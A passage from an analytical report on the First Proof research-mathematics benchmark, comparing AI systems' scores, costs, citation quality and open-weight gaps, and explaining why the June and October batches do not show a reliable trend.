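Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system. ProofCouncil missed only the problem about geodesic boundaries, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 0.67. Jiang and colleagues later ran Ansatz on the same ten problems. Its verifier accepted solutions to the same nine that ProofCouncil had solved, but no expert graded those solutions.

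Siege declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right. First Proof's chart of the scores marks missing answers only for Siege, so MerLean apparently answered all ten, getting four right and six wrong. MerLean ranks higher by the number of correct answers. If each correct answer earned 1 point and each wrong one lost 1, Siege would score 1 and MerLean −2. The actual scores included fractions, but their ranking still depends on whether wrong answers lose points.

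ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, down from about $3,200 in June, when it completed only nine problems. OpenAI's single-prompt entry cost $36, down from $117. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than OpenAI's entry, GPT-6 Astra, for about $1,850 more. In June it had one more pass than OpenAI's entry, six against five, for about $3,100 more. But ProofCouncil now cost 52 times as much as the single-prompt entry, up from 27 times. First Proof warns that the price of such computation may become a barrier to basic research in mathematics.

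The separate scores also show that correctness has improved faster than scholarship. Referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and in seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's answers had a negative average score for exposition. Under June's single grade, most of these faults would have appeared only in the written reports.

Humanize was the first entrant built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It spent about $2,000, and all its answers contained major errors. The reviewers thought it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. In May, Epoch AI had measured a lag of about four months for open-weight systems across general benchmarks, and First Proof concludes that the lag is much longer in research mathematics. That is plausible, but it rests on one entrant. Nobody tested Humanize's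 model, Kimi K3, with a single prompt or in ProofCouncil's harness, so some of the gap may be due to the way Humanize used it.

### Why the two batches do not form a trend

ProofCouncil went from six passes in June to nine in October, and OpenAI's entry went from five to seven. ProofCouncil depended mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June and on GPT-6 Astra in October, so its combined 15 out of 20 is not the result of a single system. OpenAI's entry also changed, from a "Pro" model to one without that label.

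The two batches had no problems in common, and First Proof did not run any of the June systems on the October problems. The effect of better models therefore cannot be separated from the effect of easier problems. The threshold for a pass also changed, from an editors' verdict of "minor revisions" to an average correctness score of 0.5. ProofCouncil's June total also includes a zero for Problem 6 caused by server errors.

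Even if the problems and the grading had been equivalent, the improvement could be luck. If 15 passes were distributed at random among 20 problems, ten from each batch, the October batch would get nine or more about 15% of the time. With OpenAI's 12 passes, it would get seven or more about 32% of the time. Better models probably contributed something, but these two scores are not enough to determine how much.

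The fall in cost is also hard to interpret. In June, ProofCouncil cost least to run when its critics accepted a proof quickly, so easier problems would have lowered the cost even with the same models and prices. Running the June version of ProofCouncil on the October problems would have helped answer both questions, probably for a few thousand dollars plus the referees' time.

First Proof plans a fourth batch for the first half of January 2027. It will test open-weight and closed systems separately because the gap between them is large, and aims to identify how the open-weight systems fail.
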